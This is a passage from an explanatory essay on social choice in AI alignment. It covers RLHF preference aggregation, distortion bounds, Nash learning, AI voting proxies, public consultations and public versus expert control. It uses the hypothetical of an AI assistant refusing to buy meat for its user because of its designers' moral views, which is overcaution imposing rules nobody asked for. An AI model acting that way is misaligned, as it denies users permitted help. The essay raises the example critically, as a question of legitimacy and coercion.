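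Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators always pick the answer they prefer, even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which answer is best on average, because a slight preference and a strong one produce the same choice. The reward model ranks the answers correctly if the disagreements behave like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. This is plausible for annotators who are merely careless, but not for rich and poor students. Annotators who understand the method also have a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters do under any Borda count.

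As a partial remedy, they train reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores. Developers can take a wide range as a sign that people disagree about the answer. They tested this on comparisons in which some annotators had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. One of the new models did so for 13.4% when it judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. It recognised helpful answers with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

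Judging answers by their lowest ratings gives great power to whoever objects most. This works well for keeping a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to mention the Pell Grant if some users strongly disliked reading about it.

### How much benefit the count can lose

People choose reliably when they care a great deal which answer appears, and often almost at random when they barely care. The share of comparisons that an answer wins therefore contains some information about how strongly people feel.

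Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this idea to work out how well any method of training can serve a varied population. They assume that each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer. A number *β* describes how reliably users choose the answer that benefits them more. If an answer's benefit exceeds its rival's by *d*, the user picks it with probability

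1 / (1 + *e*^(−*βd*)).

Suppose that the richer 80% of students lose 0.02 when the chatbot mentions the grant and the poorer 20% gain 1. If *β* is 5, the richer students prefer the answer that mentions it 47.5% of the time and the poorer students 99.3% of the time. Overall, that answer wins 58% of comparisons, so under a majority count the chatbot mentions the grant. If *β* is 100, the richer students prefer that answer only 12% of the time, its overall share falls to 30%, and the chatbot leaves the grant out. Making the voters more reliable worsens the result here because it becomes harder to tell from their votes how little most of them care.

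Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by what social choice theorists call distortion. This is the highest average benefit that any policy could achieve divided by the average benefit that the method achieves, in the worst possible case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that users may get only a fifth of what they could have had. They prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

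(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*^(−*β*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*β*)).

| *β* | Chance of choosing correctly when the benefit differs by 1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 5.00 |

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It trains a chatbot to choose its answers by a maximal lottery, a random choice that no other lottery beats on average. When *β* is large, standard reward learning has a distortion of at least about *β*, roughly twice the limit. Gölz and colleagues show that this distortion grows no faster than the square of *β*.

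Developers normally limit how far training can move the chatbot from the original model, and this restriction widens the gap. Nash learning keeps its guarantee relative to the best policy the restriction allows. The worst case for standard reward learning grows exponentially with *β*, and it can be arbitrarily bad even for a fixed *β* if the two answers in a pair are not chosen independently. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, does equally badly in this analysis. Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' comparisons, such as Chatbot Arena, have a similar weakness because they count votes in much the same way.

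These proofs cover worst cases, and an ordinary population may lose far less. They are still a good reason for developers to try maximal lotteries, especially since the people who comment on chatbots' answers plainly disagree with each other. But Nash learning is still not fair to minorities. When there are only two answers, it picks the one that wins most comparisons, so it too would leave out the grant when *β* is 100.

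The scale from 0 to 1 also determines how much each user counts, because it treats the most one user can gain as comparable with the most another can. This assumption is rough but tolerable for students using a chatbot. If the electorate also included salmon or digital minds, the scale would give each of them the same maximum stake as a human.

### AI representatives for people who stay at home

*Generative AI voting* (2026) used language models to simulate more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections, and compared the simulated choices with human ones. The simulated voters were more consistent in simple majority elections than in those with complicated ballots that asked for more detailed preferences.

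The experiment also tested having AI representatives vote for people who abstain. This could make the results fairer and more representative, particularly with equal shares, a counting method suited to dividing a budget between projects. Suppose 1,000 people have £100,000 to spend along the river. Each controls £100, and the supporters of a project can pool their shares to pay for it. The 350 humans who put the wild river first could therefore fund a fish ladder costing up to £35,000, even if everyone else wanted to spend the whole budget on pumps for the farms.

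Equal shares makes it less important to predict every ballot correctly, because a mistake about one group does not give another group the entire budget. It does not help with a decision that has only one winner, such as what to do with the river as a whole.

AI representatives could easily cast most of the votes. In the Cambridge budget vote, where turnout was 7.5%, representatives for everyone who didn't vote would have cast 92.5% of the ballots. If the same language model wrote all of those ballots, one bias could shift tens of thousands of votes in the same direction. Researchers can check a model's predictions against people who voted, but people who abstain may differ from voters in ways that were never recorded. It would be safer to let people see and correct their representative's ballot before it is cast, although those least interested in voting are also the least likely to check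 it.

The simulated voters were language models standing in for humans, and nobody asked for the models' own preferences. AI systems also compare answers in some kinds of chatbot training, but they do so by applying principles that developers wrote. Dogs and cats appeared in the Moral Machine's dilemmas only as potential victims, and human visitors decided what their lives were worth. The interests of animals and AIs have so far affected these systems only through human voters or designers' rules.

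### Asking the public what the rules should be

A developer can also ask the public to help write the rules. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the principles that won broad support. The vote did not bind Anthropic, but the company later added one principle from the exercise, about respecting the rights of disabled people, to the rules for its commercial models. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from various countries how its models should behave and compared their views with its own written rules. OpenAI then decided which changes to make.

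These exercises draw on a wider range of people than hired annotators, and their participants could influence general principles instead of individual chatbot answers. But a chatbot used worldwide affects many people who had no chance to take part. The company also chose the participants and the questions and decided what to do with the responses, so the exercises resemble consultations more than elections.

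Bachmann and colleagues point out that most of the important choices about an AI system come earlier, including whether to build it, what data to train it on and what goal to give it. At present, a small number of people usually make these decisions. Bachmann and colleagues would let the public influence every stage, directly or through organisations with the necessary expertise. They accept that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages, and suggest that a council of citizens advised by experts could set those weights. This would be a clear improvement on leaving everything to the developer, though somebody must still decide who may sit on the council.

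### What people say, do and would want

All these methods depend on how the system finds out what people want. It can ask them (stated preferences), watch what they do (revealed preferences) or estimate what they would want after careful reflection (idealised preferences). The Moral Machine relied on stated preferences about imaginary accidents, which may differ from what people would do when driving.

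The measured discount rates that Baum cites range from −6% to infinity, which shows how much an AI's decision can depend on the method of measurement. Suppose that irrigating the farms would bring 100 units of benefit now but cause a loss of 200 units in 50 years, when the river dries up. The AI should irrigate if the discount rate is above about 1.4% a year, because the future loss then counts for less than 100 units today, and should leave the river alone if the rate is lower. At −6%, the loss counts for about 4,400 units, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Some of the variation arises because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health. But if even part of it comes from the method, the design of the questionnaire may determine whether the AI irrigates, without any change in people's preferences.

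Baum mentions that designers could pick the method of measuring people's values that they think gives the best results, much as governments raise the number of organ donors by making donation the default. Designers could also let each person choose the method, but many people would keep the designer's default. Either way, the designer would have to decide which results are better.

Following people's idealised preferences, the ones they would have after reflection, might resolve the conflict between what they say and what they do, but Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum thinks the common-sense view that Benatar presumably started with was better. If reflection led most people to Benatar's conclusion, an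 AI following the majority's idealised preferences would act on it.

The designer must also specify how the reflection works. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to model people who had grown up together, partly because he expected this to make them nicer. Baum replies that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and that much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone. The length of the imagined reflection may matter too. For a system in use today, it seems better to ask people directly, show them where their answers conflict with their behaviour and let them revise either one. This is slower than inferring everything, but it lets voters see which preferences the system attributes to them.

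### Whether to count preferences at all

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences do not adequately represent what people value. One person may rank the wild river first because she likes fishing there, and another because he thinks nobody has the right to drain it. Their ballots are identical, but she might accept an offer of money and he might find it insulting. Some values may also be impossible to place on a single scale, so that neither of two options is better, yet they are not equally good.

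They would instead have AI systems follow standards that suit their social role, and have the people affected agree on those standards through negotiation. An AI managing the river might have to guarantee everyone drinking water, publish its measurements and never favour its owner. People who disagree about the farms could still accept all three rules. This is an attractive way to limit what an AI may do, and it requires much less information about each person. But if the negotiators cannot agree on how to share the water in a dry year, they will need another way to decide, and voting is an obvious candidate. Someone would also have to decide who may negotiate and whether anyone represents the fish.

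Even if the public could agree on a procedure, that would not settle whether the public should decide instead of experts. Steingrüber and Baum point out that RLHF leaves this open, because it is a technique for putting standards into a machine, and either experts or the public could supply the comparisons.

They think the most promising argument for public control is that an AI can coerce people. Suppose a woman's AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers think eating meat is wrong. If she cannot reasonably shop any other way, the designers have restricted her freedom because of a moral view that they cannot prove and she may reject. Giving everyone affected a say might make the restriction legitimate.

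Steingrüber and Baum raise several difficulties for this argument. If a user can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop herself, nobody has coerced her, so competition between differently designed systems might solve the problem without a vote. A vote also needs rules, such as giving everyone an equal say, and some of the people affected might reasonably reject them. If the public adopts only principles that everyone accepts, these may be too vague to guide the AI, and whoever fills in the details will again be imposing their own views. Experts might also be able to justify their decisions despite moral uncertainty, for example by weighting each moral theory and choosing the action that does best overall.

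These objections are strong for a personal assistant but much weaker for the river. People can choose different assistants, but everyone has to share the river, including those who lose the vote. The case for public control is therefore strongest where one AI controls something that people have to share. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public participation, and preventing any one AI from becoming unavoidable. For the river, experts could estimate how much water the fish need to survive, and the public could decide how much farmland to give up to provide it.
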